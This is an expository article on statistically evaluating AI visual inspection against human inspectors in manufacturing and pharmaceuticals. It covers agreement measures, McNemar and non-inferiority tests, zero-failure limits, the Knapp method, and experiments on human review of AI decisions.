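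Kappa still depends heavily on the proportion of defective parts in the test. If the plant kept the 100 defective parts but tested only 100 good ones, raw agreement would fall to 88.5% while kappa rose to 0.77, although neither the tool nor the inspectors had changed. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* likewise describes how, for a given percentage of agreement, kappa is lower when the categories are more unbalanced. A supplier's kappa from a balanced demonstration set is therefore not comparable with one from a production line.

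Kappa also treats both kinds of disagreement alike. In an invented example, the FDA compares two new tests with an established method on 572 people. Each new test agrees with the established method on 552 of them, and kappa is 0.78 for both. But one misses 19 of the 59 people the established method flags, while the other misses 1 of 41. The agency therefore discourages reporting overall agreement or kappa alone. It asks for the share of the established method's positives that the new test also flags, and the share of its negatives that the new test also passes.

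On the hypothetical line, the inspectors reject 478 parts, but 398 of them are good and should have been accepted. The tool rejects only 17% of the 478. That rate looks terrible without knowledge of the inspectors' errors, which no measure of agreement can reveal. In the cube study, the machine agreed with manual sorting on 82.5% of 154 acceptable cubes and 87.6% of 241 defective ones. According to the paper, perfect agreement was not to be expected, because the manual result depends on the operator and possibly on neighbouring cubes in the test array. The machine may have been right about many or very few of the 57 disputed cubes.

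### Testing whether one catches more

Once the panel has settled the disagreements, the plant can test whether the tool really catches more defects. The 75 defective parts that both caught and the 5 that both missed don't help to separate them. McNemar's test uses only the 20 that one caught and the other missed. If the tool and the inspectors were equally good, each of these would be as likely to fall on one side as the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is the difference between the two counts divided by the square root of their sum:

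z = (15 − 5) / √(15 + 5) = 2.24

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.025, so equally good judges would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in 40. For good parts, the counts are 394 and 195, which gives a z of 8.2 and leaves no real doubt that the tool makes fewer false rejects.

With so few disputed defects, the version of the test matters. The exact version, which uses coin-toss probabilities, gives a p-value of 0.041. The "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split, gives 0.027. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs and no real difference. With a 5% false-alarm rate allowed, the exact version's rate never reached 4%, so it needs more data than necessary to detect a real difference. The ordinary version exceeded 5% in 29% of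 scenarios, though never by much, and the mid-p version never exceeded it. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for evaluating AI models, also notes that the mid-p version is often preferred for small and moderate samples. A plant should state in advance which version it will use, because a split of 14 to 5 would be significant at the 5% level by the mid-p version (0.041) but not by the exact one (0.064).

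McNemar's test does not require knowing how many defects both the tool and the inspectors missed. The ratio of their catch rates, here 90 to 80, does not require it either, because the total number of defects cancels out. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* states its hypotheses in terms of this ratio. To calculate the ratio, the panel must also examine the 79 parts that both rejected, since four of them are good.

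McNemar's test assumes that defects are independent of one another, but in factories they often aren't. A worn cutter may scratch thirty parts in a row, and the AI tool will probably catch all of the scratches or none. The test would count them as thirty pieces of evidence, although they amount to little more than one. Warren and colleagues used a version of the test adapted to clustered data. A plant could do the same, or count each run of identical defects once.

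### Showing that the tool is no worse

A plant may only want to know that the tool is no worse than its inspectors. A non-significant McNemar result doesn't show this, since a test on five defects would almost never find a difference. In a non-inferiority test, the plant chooses a margin, δ, the largest loss in catch rate it would tolerate, and accepts the tool only if the data rule out a loss that large. Shan, Amei and Young (2015), in *Efficient Noninferiority Testing Procedures for Simultaneously Assessing Sensitivity and Specificity*, define θ as the new method's rate minus the old one's. The null hypothesis is that θ ≤ −δ, and the test statistic is the sum of δ and the estimate of θ, divided by the estimate's standard error.

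In the example, θ is (15 − 5) / 100, or 10 percentage points. A simple formula gives a standard error of √(20 − 10²/100) / 100, or about 4.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 18.5 points. With a margin of 5 points, the tool passes because the whole interval lies above −5. The interval also lies above zero, so the tool is better.

The plant needs far more data if the tool is exactly as good as the inspectors. Suppose each catches 80% of defects, and they disagree on a fifth of the defective parts. For an 80% chance of passing a one-sided test at the 5% level, the plant needs roughly 6.2 × 0.20 / δ² defective parts, where δ is the margin by which the tool's catch rate may fall below the inspectors'. With a 5-point margin (δ = 0.05), that is about 500 parts, or ten days of production. With a 2-point margin, it is about 3,100, or two months.

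The choice of margin often gets too little thought. Warren and colleagues fixed theirs at 5 points in advance and found that the AI arm's sensitivity was 1.2 points higher, with an interval from −0.7 to 3.2. *Study of Bladder Cancer Detection in Standard White Light Versus AI-Supported Endoscopy-02*, a trial of AI support for finding bladder tumours, also used 5%, because a large meta-analysis had put the existing method's sensitivity at 71%, give or take 5. That range shows how precisely the existing method's sensitivity is known, not how many extra missed tumours would be acceptable. On the hypothetical line, losing 5 points of sensitivity would send out 2.5 more defective parts a day, and the plant should decide whether that is acceptable.

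If the tool must match the process it replaces, with no margin allowed, a tool exactly as good as the inspectors would pass only about one time in 20. The plant therefore needs either a clearly better tool or an agreed margin.

False rejects and missed defects need separate margins, and the tool should meet both. A plant should test each error separately at the 5% level. Shan and colleagues instead test them together, using two significance levels that multiply to 5%, or about 22% each. This works if the tool is exactly at the limit on both measures, but a tool that missed too many defects and made almost no false rejects would pass more than one time in five. They are right to warn about small samples, though. With 20 defective and 20 good items and margins of 5 points, tools at the limit passed 12.9% of the time under the usual approximation instead of the intended 5%, while exact methods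 kept the rate to 5%.

### When the tool makes no mistakes

A plant may have a critical defect, such as a crack, that the tool has never missed. The true miss rate is still unlikely to be zero. If the tool misses a share p of such defects, its chance of catching n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

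*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives this formula for drug trials in which no patient has a side effect. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the limit is about 3/n. *The First Positive* (2022) calls this the "rule of three" and reports that it is accurate to the nearest percentage point when n exceeds 30.

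Manufacturers use the same calculation under other names. A guest column in Pharmaceutical Online (2016) gives 299 as the number of parts that must all pass for 95% confidence that at least 99% are sound. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* rounds this up to 300. ASTM's standard E2334 (2023) is for samples that contain no faulty items.

For false accepts, n is the number of defective parts in the test. Suppose a plant has run 10,000 parts, 50 of them defective, without a false accept. The tool could still be missing 3/50, or 6%, of defects. Dividing by all the parts instead gives 3/10,000, or 0.03%, which is a fair limit on false accepts per part made as long as the defect rate doesn't change. If a damaged mould later made a fifth of the parts defective, a 6% miss rate would let 120 defective parts through every day.

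To bring the limit on the miss rate down to 1%, the plant needs 300 defective parts with no misses. If 0.5% of parts are defective, collecting them takes 6 days. If the critical defect turns up once a day, it takes 300 days and three million parts.

Even a tool that misses only 1 defect in 1,000 has a 26% chance of failing such a test by missing at least one of the 300 defects. A single miss raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 1% to about 1.6%, so the plan should state in advance whether the plant will then extend the test, retrain the tool or reject it.

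If the plant has other evidence, such as results from the same camera on a similar line, a Bayesian analysis can combine it with the new results. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2022), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, favour this approach, arguing that it is "better to be candid than conservative". They warn that a cautious upper limit may cause problems when used in later calculations. A plant that budgeted for recalls with the 1% figure would be treating the worst plausible rate as the expected one. Even if the plant began by considering every miss rate equally likely, the average estimated miss rate after 300 catches in a row would be 0.33%. But when only ten cracks are available, the answer depends largely on the earlier evidence, which may come from the supplier. The method therefore suits cost planning better than an acceptance test.

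### Defects that neither side flags

The five defective parts that both the tool and the inspectors passed in the two-day example never reach the panel. If the plant corrects only the disagreements and assumes every agreement was right, it will count 99 defects, of which the tool caught 94 and the inspectors 84. Both catch rates will be about 5 points too high. In the FDA's invented example of 220 patients, the two methods agree on 211 and are both wrong about seven of those 211. The agency knows of no valid way to estimate accuracy by resolving only the disagreements, even with a perfect reference.

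The standard remedy is to check a random sample of the agreements as well. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* gives a way to estimate both error rates from such a sample and finds that this design uses the reference tests efficiently. In the factory example, a panel could easily check the 79 parts that both rejected. Checking the 19,312 that both accepted is much harder, because the panel would have to examine an average of nearly 3,900 to find one defect. If it examined 1,000 and found none, which is the most likely result, the rule of three would still allow up to 58 hidden defects among the 19,312. The tool's true catch rate could then be as low as 59%.

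Statistical models can estimate accuracy without a reference decision, but the FDA warns that models which fit the data equally well may give very different estimates. For a line with few defects, adding defective parts is more practical.

### Seeded defects

A plant that deliberately adds defective parts to the line knows how many it added, so it can count the ones that both the tool and the inspectors missed. It must mark these parts so that neither the camera nor the inspectors can detect the marks. Adding ten cracked parts a day would supply the 300 cracks needed for the zero-error test in 30 days instead of 300 days. Someone must account for every added part before the goods leave, or a defective one could reach a customer.

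The results apply only to defects like those in the seeded parts. The FDA describes a similar problem in medical studies that include very healthy and very sick people but leave out the difficult cases in between, which makes a test look better than it is. A factory's collection of known bad parts consists mostly of parts that inspectors caught, so it will lack the defects they habitually miss, and the inspectors will score too well. Better seeds include customer returns, parts that failed a later test, and parts close to the acceptance limit. Running the same 30 cracked parts through ten times still tests only 30 cracks, not 300. Medicine makers often use the Knapp method, which bases its reference on repeated human inspection of each container.

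Seeding may also change how inspectors behave. People who find a crack every few minutes will probably start looking for cracks, so the plant should add seeds infrequently and at irregular intervals. It should report the catch rate for seeds separately from the rate for natural defects.

### Estimating what both sides missed

Capture-recapture can estimate the total number of defects without seeding. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) explain in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* how software engineers borrowed the method from biologists, who use it to count animals. A biologist catches some animals, marks them, releases them and later catches a second group. If most of the second group are already marked, the population is probably not much larger than the first group. In a factory, the defects the inspectors find are the first group, and the defects the tool finds are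 the second.

In the example, the inspectors found 80 defective parts and the tool found 90, including 75 that the inspectors also found. The tool therefore found 75 of the inspectors' 80, or 94%. If it also found 94% of all defective parts, the total would be 80 × 90 / 75 = 96. Together, the inspectors and the tool found 95 different defective parts, so the method estimates that one defective part was missed by both, when the actual number was five.

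The estimate is too low because the formula assumes that a defect one side misses is no harder than average for the other. Suppose ten of the 100 defects were very faint. The inspectors caught two of those and 87% of the rest, while the tool caught four or five of them and 95% of the rest. Even if their misses were unrelated within each group, the inspectors would catch about 80 defects in total and the tool about 90, with about 75 caught by both. Few of the faint defects appear in either catch, so they hardly affect the overlap. If the tool and the inspectors had opposite weaknesses, the overlap would be smaller and the estimate too high, but shared difficulty seems more likely when both rely on what is visible on the surface.

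Research on software inspection supports the same conclusion. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, found that capture-recapture underestimated the remaining faults because its assumptions did not fully hold, and they improved it with a correction based on experience. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* found no version accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. El-Emam and Laitenberger had more favourable results with simulations of two inspectors, in which Chapman's version of the method led to better decisions about whether to reinspect a document than the usual practice of never reinspecting. These results are compatible, since a rough count may be enough to decide whether to reinspect, but an acceptance test needs the miss rate itself.

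Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, recommend reporting an interval with the estimate. In the example, a standard formula gives an interval from 95 to 98, which excludes the true figure of 100. The interval accounts only for random sampling error, so more data would narrow it around the wrong number. A plant can use the estimate as a minimum. A high estimate of the defects missed by both the tool and the inspectors is a reason to stop and investigate, but a low one is weak evidence that few got through.

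### Splitting the results

A good overall result may hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose the 100 defects in the example were of three types.

| Defect | Number | Caught by inspectors | Caught by tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratches | 60 | 43 | 57 |
| Dents | 30 | 28 | 28 |
| Cracks | 10 | 9 | 5 |

The tool is better overall only because it is good at finding scratches. It misses half the cracks, which may be the only defects that can hurt anyone. The inspectors caught four cracks that the tool missed, and the tool caught none that they missed. The mid-p version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.06, so the difference isn't significant at the usual level. That doesn't show that the tool finds cracks as well as the inspectors do, so a sensible plant would seed more cracks, or keep people on crack inspection until it had.

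Performance also varies with conditions. *Intelligent 5S Audit* (2025) compared AI with human auditors on photographs from the car industry, using the five categories of the 5S method for keeping workplaces orderly. Kappa averaged 0.75, with 0.83 for spotting unnecessary items and 0.65 for judging whether things were in their proper places. The paper suggests changing light and temporarily moved materials as likely reasons. The figures are uncertain because they come from only 75 images taken in one week, but light and clutter also change between day and night in a factory. In the cube study, the measured hole positions formed two clusters, possibly because the drilling machines differed slightly. A plant with several machines should therefore split its results by machine as well as by product and shift. It should also split them by inspector, because a team that averages 80% may include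 someone who catches 95%, and the tool would be a poor replacement for that person.

Splitting the results into subgroups leaves fewer defects in each. Three defect types, four products and three shifts make 36 groups, so the 100 defects would average fewer than three per group. Warren and colleagues studied more than 45,000 women, yet 25 of their 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 positive cases. On one manufacturer's X-ray machines, the AI arm's sensitivity was 5.7 points lower than the human arm's. That estimate came from only 35 cases, with an interval from −14.3 to 0, and a few of the 29 subgroups will look bad by chance.

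A plant should choose in advance a few subgroups, such as a shift or a product, where a bad result would change its decision, and seed enough defects to test the tool properly in each. False rejects are easier to compare across subgroups because they are much more common than missed defects. Within a week or two, the plant could see whether the tool rejects more good parts at night or on a particular product.

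## Tests of AI inspection against human inspection

Makers of injectable medicines must check every filled container for particles, cracks and other faults, and they have compared machines with human inspectors for more than 40 years. Gassenbauer (2025), in *Application of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Context of Visual Inspection*, attributes a third of the FDA's recall notices for sterile injectables between 2017 and 2021 to visible particles. In a 2023 industry survey that Gassenbauer cites, about half of the 172 responding sites still inspected by eye, and 57% planned to automate. In Europe, manufacturers usually use the Knapp method to meet the Annex 1 requirement that a machine be at least as good as manual inspection.

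### The Knapp method

Knapp (1999), in *The Scientific Basis for Visible Particle Inspection*, traces the method to the drug company Schering-Plough. The company had built a semi-automated system to clear a backlog of a life-saving antibiotic and needed to validate it, which was difficult because inspectors don't give the same answer every time. Knapp recounts a 1940 court case in which the FDA claimed that a company's ampoules contained particles. The FDA's inspector was asked on the witness stand to separate the contaminated ampoules from the good ones and failed, and the court dismissed the case.

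Knapp and Kushner (1980), in *Generalized Methodology For Evaluation of Parenteral Inspection Procedures*, treated inspection by people or machines as probabilistic. Each container has some probability of rejection, which depends largely on the size and contrast of the particle inside. The United States Pharmacopeia, which sets quality standards for medicines, takes the same view in *〈1790〉 Visual Inspection of Injections*.

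A3P's *Improving the efficiency & reliability of AVI qualification* (2023) describes how the drug maker LEO Pharma applied the method at a French plant. The plant made a test kit in which 10% of the containers held a particle of glass, steel, plastic, fibre or piston seal, in several sizes, and the rest were good. Five inspectors each inspected every container ten times. A container's probability of detection was the share of its 50 judgements that were rejections.

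The plant then sorted the containers into three zones by how often inspectors rejected them: accept (below 30%), grey (30% to below 70%) and reject (70% or above). Knapp describes the zones as a statistical version of the "good-good, gray, bad-bad" categories that inspectors already used informally. The limits are based on how reliably people see a particle, not on how much harm it could do.

Only containers in the reject zone count towards the result. The plant averaged the inspectors' detection rates for these containers, ran the same containers through the machine 50 times, and averaged the machine's rates. The machine passes if its average is at least as high as the inspectors'.

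Here is an invented example with ten defective vials, each inspected 50 times by people and 50 times by a machine.

| Vial | Particle | Rejected by inspectors | Rejected by machine | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large glass | 100% | 100% | Reject |
| 2 | Large rubber | 98% | 100% | Reject |
| 3 | Steel | 94% | 100% | Reject |
| 4 | Small glass | 90% | 100% | Reject |
| 5 | Long fibre | 80% | 40% | Reject |
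| 6 | Small rubber | 72% | 98% | Reject |
| 7 | Plastic | 60% | 90% | Grey |
| 8 | Short fibre | 40% | 20% | Grey |
| 9 | Tiny glass | 20% | 70% | Accept |
| 10 | Tiny plastic | 4% | 10% | Accept |

The inspectors average 534 / 6 = 89.0% on the six vials in the reject zone, and the machine averages 538 / 6 = 89.7%. The machine passes even though it misses the long fibre more often than not, because its good results on glass and rubber raise its average. *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use*, an ECA guide (Posset, Krumbein and colleagues, 2025), recommends comparing the rates within each defect category. That would reveal the problem if the plant had made fibres a separate category.

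The result also depends on borderline vials. If the inspectors had rejected vial 6 on 34 occasions instead of 36, its rejection rate would have been 68%, which falls in the grey zone. The inspectors' average would then be 92.4% and the machine's 88.0%, so the same machine would fail. Chance alone can easily cause such a change, because a vial with a true rejection probability of 70% may be rejected in anywhere from 57% to 83% of 50 inspections. A real kit therefore needs far more than six vials in the reject zone.

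Zone limits have a second, smaller effect, which is to set the benchmark slightly too high. Some vials get into the reject zone because the inspectors happened to do well on them, and those same results also count towards the inspectors' average. An error in this direction is safer when a machine is about to replace people, because the machine has to meet a higher standard.

Good vials don't count towards the pass mark, so a machine that rejected everything would score 100%. Knapp and Kushner judged false rejects separately, as part of the cost of an inspection in labour and wasted good material. Posset and colleagues let a plant leave good units out of the kit when it tests the machine against fixed detection rates, on the grounds that machines don't get biased or tired. That is true, but such a kit can't be used to measure false rejects, so the plant has to measure them on ordinary production.

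LEO Pharma's product contains harmless bubbles, and if a machine rejects a vial because of a bubble, the rejection counts as detecting a particle in the same vial. To rule this out, staff had to check the saved images, and the first tests produced about 4,000 image sequences. To reduce the number of runs, the plant used statistical tables by Knapp and Lee Abramson. For a detection rate of 88%, the tables give a constant of 914. Dividing this by the number of containers in the reject zone and rounding up gives the number of runs, so 80 containers need 12 runs and 30 containers need 31.

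This formula lets repeated runs make up for a shortage of containers, but, as with seeded defects, they add no new examples. A neural network's blind spots can be hard to predict, so a plant testing one would do better to add containers than to repeat runs.

ISPE, too, has pointed to limitations in the method and published an alternative, attribute agreement analysis, which resembles the repeated-judgement studies that car-parts suppliers use.

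### What human inspectors detect

The benchmark in a Knapp test depends heavily on what is in the kit. *Filling the Pharmacopeial Gaps of Visual Inspection* (Narhi, Bou-Assaf and colleagues, 2021) summarises studies in which researchers put particles of known size, mostly polystyrene beads, into containers. Inspectors detected fewer than 5% of particles smaller than 50 micrometres (µm), 70% of those between 50 and 100 µm, and more than 95% of most particles above 200 µm.

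Another set of figures comes from John Shabushnig of Pfizer, quoted in Fierce Pharma's *Particle detection pits man against machine*. For a 10 mL vial of clear liquid, he puts the chance of detection at just above zero for a 50 µm particle, 40% at 100 µm and over 95% at 200 µm. The two sources agree at both ends of the size range but differ at 100 µm, which Shabushnig's figure places in the grey zone and the other source's places in the reject zone. Small changes in lighting, liquid or bead type probably matter most in this middle range.

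Beads are also the easiest particles to see. Narhi and colleagues note that fibres can be harder to detect, and that clumps of protein blend into the surrounding liquid because the two bend light almost equally. *Definition of Particle Visibility Threshold in Parenteral Drug Products* (Fedorowicz, Zerr and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the difference between particle types disappears when size is measured by visible area instead of length. Under constant conditions, particles of various shapes became visible at the same equivalent diameter, meaning the diameter of a circle with the same area. A fibre 1,000 µm long and 15 µm wide has an equivalent diameter of only about 138 µm, so inspectors could well miss it even though it is a millimetre long. The threshold also varied with the type of container and how full it was.

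A detection rate for human inspectors therefore means little unless the reader knows what equipment they used. The reader also needs their false-reject rate. The inspectors at Sandia who caught 85% of defective parts also rejected 35% of the good ones, according to See, who calls this an unusually high scrap rate. On the hypothetical line, that would mean nearly 3,500 false rejects a day. A camera that caught fewer defects than those inspectors could still be far more useful if it rejected far fewer good parts.

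Test conditions probably also make human inspectors look better than they are in routine work. Posset and colleagues recommend that inspectors look at each container for about five seconds against a white background and five against a black one, with a break after about 30 minutes. Regulators sometimes expect companies to test inspectors when they are tired at the end of a shift, but Posset and colleagues doubt this can work, because exam nerves counteract fatigue. If they are right, a Knapp test measures unusually alert inspectors looking at a kit with far more defects than they would normally see. A machine that matches them in the test may well beat them in routine work, provided its own performance doesn't drop outside the test.

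### Deep learning on image sets

Conventional inspection machines follow a "vision recipe", in which an engineer decides which image features indicate a defect and sets the rules for rejection. A deep-learning model learns the features from example images, which should help where rules are hard to write. *Inspection of Defective Glass Bottle Mouths Using Machine Learning* gives an example from cosmetics. Conventional image processing can find chips in plain bottle mouths, but it is less accurate on threaded ones because the screw threads scatter light.

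Much of the research uses public image sets, which let developers compare models on identical pictures. Zanon Diaz, Siogkas and Corcoran (2025), in *Dual-Mode Deep Anomaly Detection for Medical Manufacturing*, used a set showing seals on sterile packaging. They trained a network only on good seals because defective ones are scarce. The network learns to redraw a good seal from a compressed version of the image. It redraws defective seals badly, so the difference between the original image and the redrawn one serves as a defect score. The method did better than several earlier algorithms, but the paper does not compare it with human inspectors.

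Zanon Diaz and colleagues set the rule for the score at which a seal fails in advance, and they criticise studies that report the best accuracy a model could have reached with a threshold chosen afterwards. One version of their rule sets the threshold two standard deviations above the average score of good seals, so about 97.7% of good seals pass and the other 2.3% are falsely rejected by design. On the hypothetical line, that would be about 230 good parts a day, more than the inspectors' 199. A second version, for plants that have collected enough defects, picks the threshold that classifies the most images correctly. This treats a false accept and a false reject as equally bad, which few plants making sterile products would accept.

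Studies of AI inspection often compare models with people only indirectly. *DualFusionNet* reports 99.74% accuracy for a model that inspects fabric surfaces and compares this with the 60% to 75% reported for human inspectors in the textile literature. It concludes that the model would reduce missed defects from 25–40% to below 1%. But the people and the model inspected different items, and when defects are rare, a model can miss many of them and still have high overall accuracy.

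The same paper cites a better comparison, from a working fabric line, in which people and an automated system judged the same images. People took about 2 seconds per image and classified 75% correctly, while the system took 0.125 seconds and had a detection rate of 96.6%. The difference in speed is much more certain than the difference in accuracy, because the two percentages may not measure quite the same thing.

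### Tests on real products

Tests on physical products tend to be small. *Integration of Machine Vision and PLC-Based Control for Scalable Quality Inspection* describes a commercial deep-learning tool that sorted car wiring connectors into good, bad and not fully visible. After training on 300 labelled images, 100 per category, it reached 95% accuracy. At that rate, it would make 500 mistakes a day on the hypothetical line, where the inspectors make 209. The comparison is rough because a third of the training images showed good parts, while nearly all parts on the line are good. The accuracy figure also doesn't distinguish between passing bad connectors and rejecting good ones.

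*Comparing visual inspection methods for parenteral products in hospital pharmacy* reports 96 inspections of 16 vials. People made no errors, with or without equipment that presented the vials to them. The fully automated system was wrong on 75% of the 10 mL vials and 22% of the 50 mL vials. It failed to recognise empty vials, mistook scratches on the glass for the liquid's surface, and missed defects on the container wall.

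The test showed that this machine was unfit for the job, but 16 vials are too few to show that people are nearly perfect. Even if all 16 had been defective, catching every one would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 17%. The paper attributes part of the machine's poor performance to how the liquid was swirled, since a particle that is not suspended in front of the camera will not appear in the image. Better software would not fix that, so a plant has to test the whole machine, including the part that spins the vials.

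Earlier tests of machine learning on liquids show how the choice of items can decide the result. In *Intelligent Foreign Particle Inspection Machine for Injection Liquid Examination*, skilled workers picked out 112 bottles of glucose solution with typical particles, and a machine that used a neural network detected 111 of them (99.1%). Because the workers had chosen the bottles, their score was 100% by construction, and the test excluded any particle they couldn't see. In a more revealing experiment in the same paper, workers inspected a batch, the machine re-inspected the bottles they had passed, and workers then checked whatever the machine rejected. This method can uncover defects that people missed.

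*HOG-SVM Impurity Detection Method for Chinese Liquor (Baijiu)* reports a version of the Knapp test for another system, which inspects bottles of baijiu, a Chinese spirit. Six workers inspected batches of 100 bottles, of which 25 contained many impurities, 25 contained a few, and 50 were chosen at random. At least half the bottles were contaminated, compared with about 10% in a typical medicines kit, so the workers had good reason to expect a defect in the next bottle.

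The most complete count of both errors comes from outside manufacturing. In *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*, security inspectors and a contraband-detection model judged the same 33,819 images, and an expert then reassessed the decisions.

| | Inspectors | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly rejected, out of 8,627 | 7,787 (90.3%) | 8,288 (96.1%) |
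| False accepts | 840 | 339 |
| False rejects, out of 25,192 | 1,224 (4.9%) | 4,952 (19.7%) |

The model found 501 more prohibited items and raised 3,728 more false alarms, or about seven for each extra find. That ratio may be acceptable at a checkpoint, but a quarter of the images in this set should have been rejected. On the hypothetical line, where one part in 200 is defective, a model with the same error rates would catch about three more defects a day and reject nearly 1,500 more good parts, or roughly 500 for each extra defect.

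The expert found no defective items among the 19,495 images that both the inspectors and the model had cleared. If their misses were unrelated, there should have been about 38. If the same items were hard for both, there should have been more. The expert may have missed them too, in which case both catch rates in the table are a little too high.

### From a passed test to use without review

Gassenbauer reports that several equipment makers, including Körber, Syntegon and Stevanato, already sell inspection machines with AI software. Few published tests give the same injectables to such software and to the inspectors it would replace, and count both missed defects and false rejects. Manufacturers probably have better data in their validation files, which outsiders can't examine.

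Even a good test of this kind relies on defects that someone selected or made. *Development of an Adaptable Qualification Test Set* (van den Born-Bondt, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Dutch hospital pharmacy made its own kits for training and qualifying inspectors. Staff chipped glass from the tip of a pipette, cut slivers from rubber stoppers with a scalpel, pulled fibres from paper towels and used talc to imitate other particles. Inspectors compared these defects with ones from routine production, and staff adjusted any that looked wrong. The pharmacy considered the kits a clear improvement on real rejects, because small batches don't yield a wide range of defects in a reasonable time.

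These kits suit their purpose, but they can overstate how well an AI model performs. A model trained on scalpel-cut rubber may learn to recognise the clean edges, then do well on a test kit made the same way and worse on rubber torn off by a filling needle. A simulated defect that looks real to an inspector may also look different to a camera. Posset and colleagues accept simulated defects if the plant has shown that they match real ones in the physical and optical properties that affect detection by the machine, such as size, shape, colour and movement. It is hard to know which properties those are for a neural network. The surest check is to keep back some real rejects and customer returns for the final test, even if there are only a few.

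Two qualified people in the Dutch pharmacy also confirmed each defect in the kit by eye. That is reasonable for testing people, but if a plant used the kit to test a camera, the result would cover only defects that people can see. The Knapp method has the same limit. It can establish that a machine is as good as the inspectors at finding the defects they find, but a patient might still receive a vial with a particle that both miss.

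A few days of qualification testing cannot replace ongoing monitoring, because production conditions change. The plant runs a fixed qualification kit with clean lenses and correctly set lamps, but over the following year it may change its stopper supplier, or a lamp may fade. Zanon Diaz and colleagues list sensitivity to changes in lighting among the limitations of their method. Partly for that reason, they add a second score that tracks whether new images still resemble the training images.

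Passing a Knapp test, with separate results for each defect type and a measured false-reject rate, is decent evidence for letting a machine sort vials without a person checking each one. Plants have relied on such evidence for conventional machines for decades, but with some human inspection. According to Narhi and colleagues, plants that automate the inspection of every container often have people re-inspect the containers the machine rejects and check a sample from the batch. Using the Knapp method to justify dropping that sample check too would go beyond established practice. High accuracy on a public image set justifies little more than starting a parallel stage.

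## Experiments on people who check AI decisions

A head-to-head test measures the tool and the inspectors separately, but in the full-review stage they work together. Full review is worthwhile only if people correct more mistakes than they introduce. Several controlled experiments address this, though few involve factory workers.

### Siemens workers inspecting circuit boards

The experiment closest to a plant's full-review stage took place at a Siemens factory in Switzerland in 2021. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, 2024) gave 48 workers 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 photographs of circuit boards. Twenty-eight of the boards (14%) had missing, wrong or faulty components. Every worker saw a reference picture of a faultless board and the tool's quality score, where anything below 90 out of 100 suggested a defect.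 A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap that coloured the area where the tool had detected a possible fault.

| | Tool alone | Workers with score | Workers with score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective boards caught | 92.9% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Good boards rejected | 1.7% | 4.8% | 0.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Tool's wrong outputs corrected | – | 86.4% | 96.9% |
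| Tool's correct outputs changed | – | 6.5% | 1.4% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective boards caught and the share of good boards passed, so the false-reject rates in the table can be calculated from the other two figures. The heatmap improved every measure, and both groups took about five seconds per board.

Workers who saw only the score did worse than the tool alone on both kinds of error. Workers with heatmaps caught the same share of defects as the tool, and did better overall almost entirely because they accepted good boards that it had wrongly flagged.

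Judging from the figures, the tool appears to have missed two defects and raised three false alarms on the 200 boards. Workers corrected most of these mistakes. But workers who saw only the score missed about five defects each on average, at least four of which the tool had correctly flagged. The tool had also flagged most of the defects that workers with heatmaps missed. Workers in this experiment erred mainly by dismissing correct alarms, rather than by trusting the tool too much.

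The experiment had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the score helped. The correction rates also depend on the same five boards. Senoner and colleagues excluded six workers who ran out of time and two who approved every board. Including them did not change the conclusion about heatmaps, but a plant can't exclude reviewers who approve everything.

In a parallel experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. They caught 90.4% of lesions with or without a heatmap, compared with 71.4% for the AI tool alone, but they also raised many more false alarms. The heatmap reduced these false alarms, but radiologists with the heatmap corrected slightly fewer of the tool's mistakes (50.8%) than those without it (57.7%).

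A heatmap can also point to the wrong place. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, simulated inspection in a chocolate factory. Participants always saw whether the AI had classified a mould of chocolate bars as faulty, and half the time they also saw a box around the supposed fault. The boxes made them faster, and more accurate when the box was in the right place. When the AI was right about a mould but the box marked an intact bar, people made more errors. Eye tracking showed that they spent less time searching the rest of the mould and looked at the real fault less often. A plant should therefore test both its tool's verdicts and the locations it highlights.

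Later work has built on the Siemens result more than tested it. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) used the circuit-board heatmap as one of its scenarios and added explanations written by a language model. It measured how well participants felt they understood the heatmap and how much they trusted it, which may have little to do with how many defects they would catch.

Experiments in other fields also find that people using AI often do worse than the AI alone. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), every worker improved with advice from an AI that was 85% accurate, but only 24.7% matched or beat that accuracy. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) found that experts who used AI to check their scoring of sleep recordings typically did not beat the AI at identifying individual events, though they often beat it on the total counts that matter to doctors.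 To measure what full review adds, a plant should compare its reviewers' final decisions with the tool's outputs as well as with unaided inspection.

### Automation bias

Other experiments have found strong automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, a wrong suggestion cut the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

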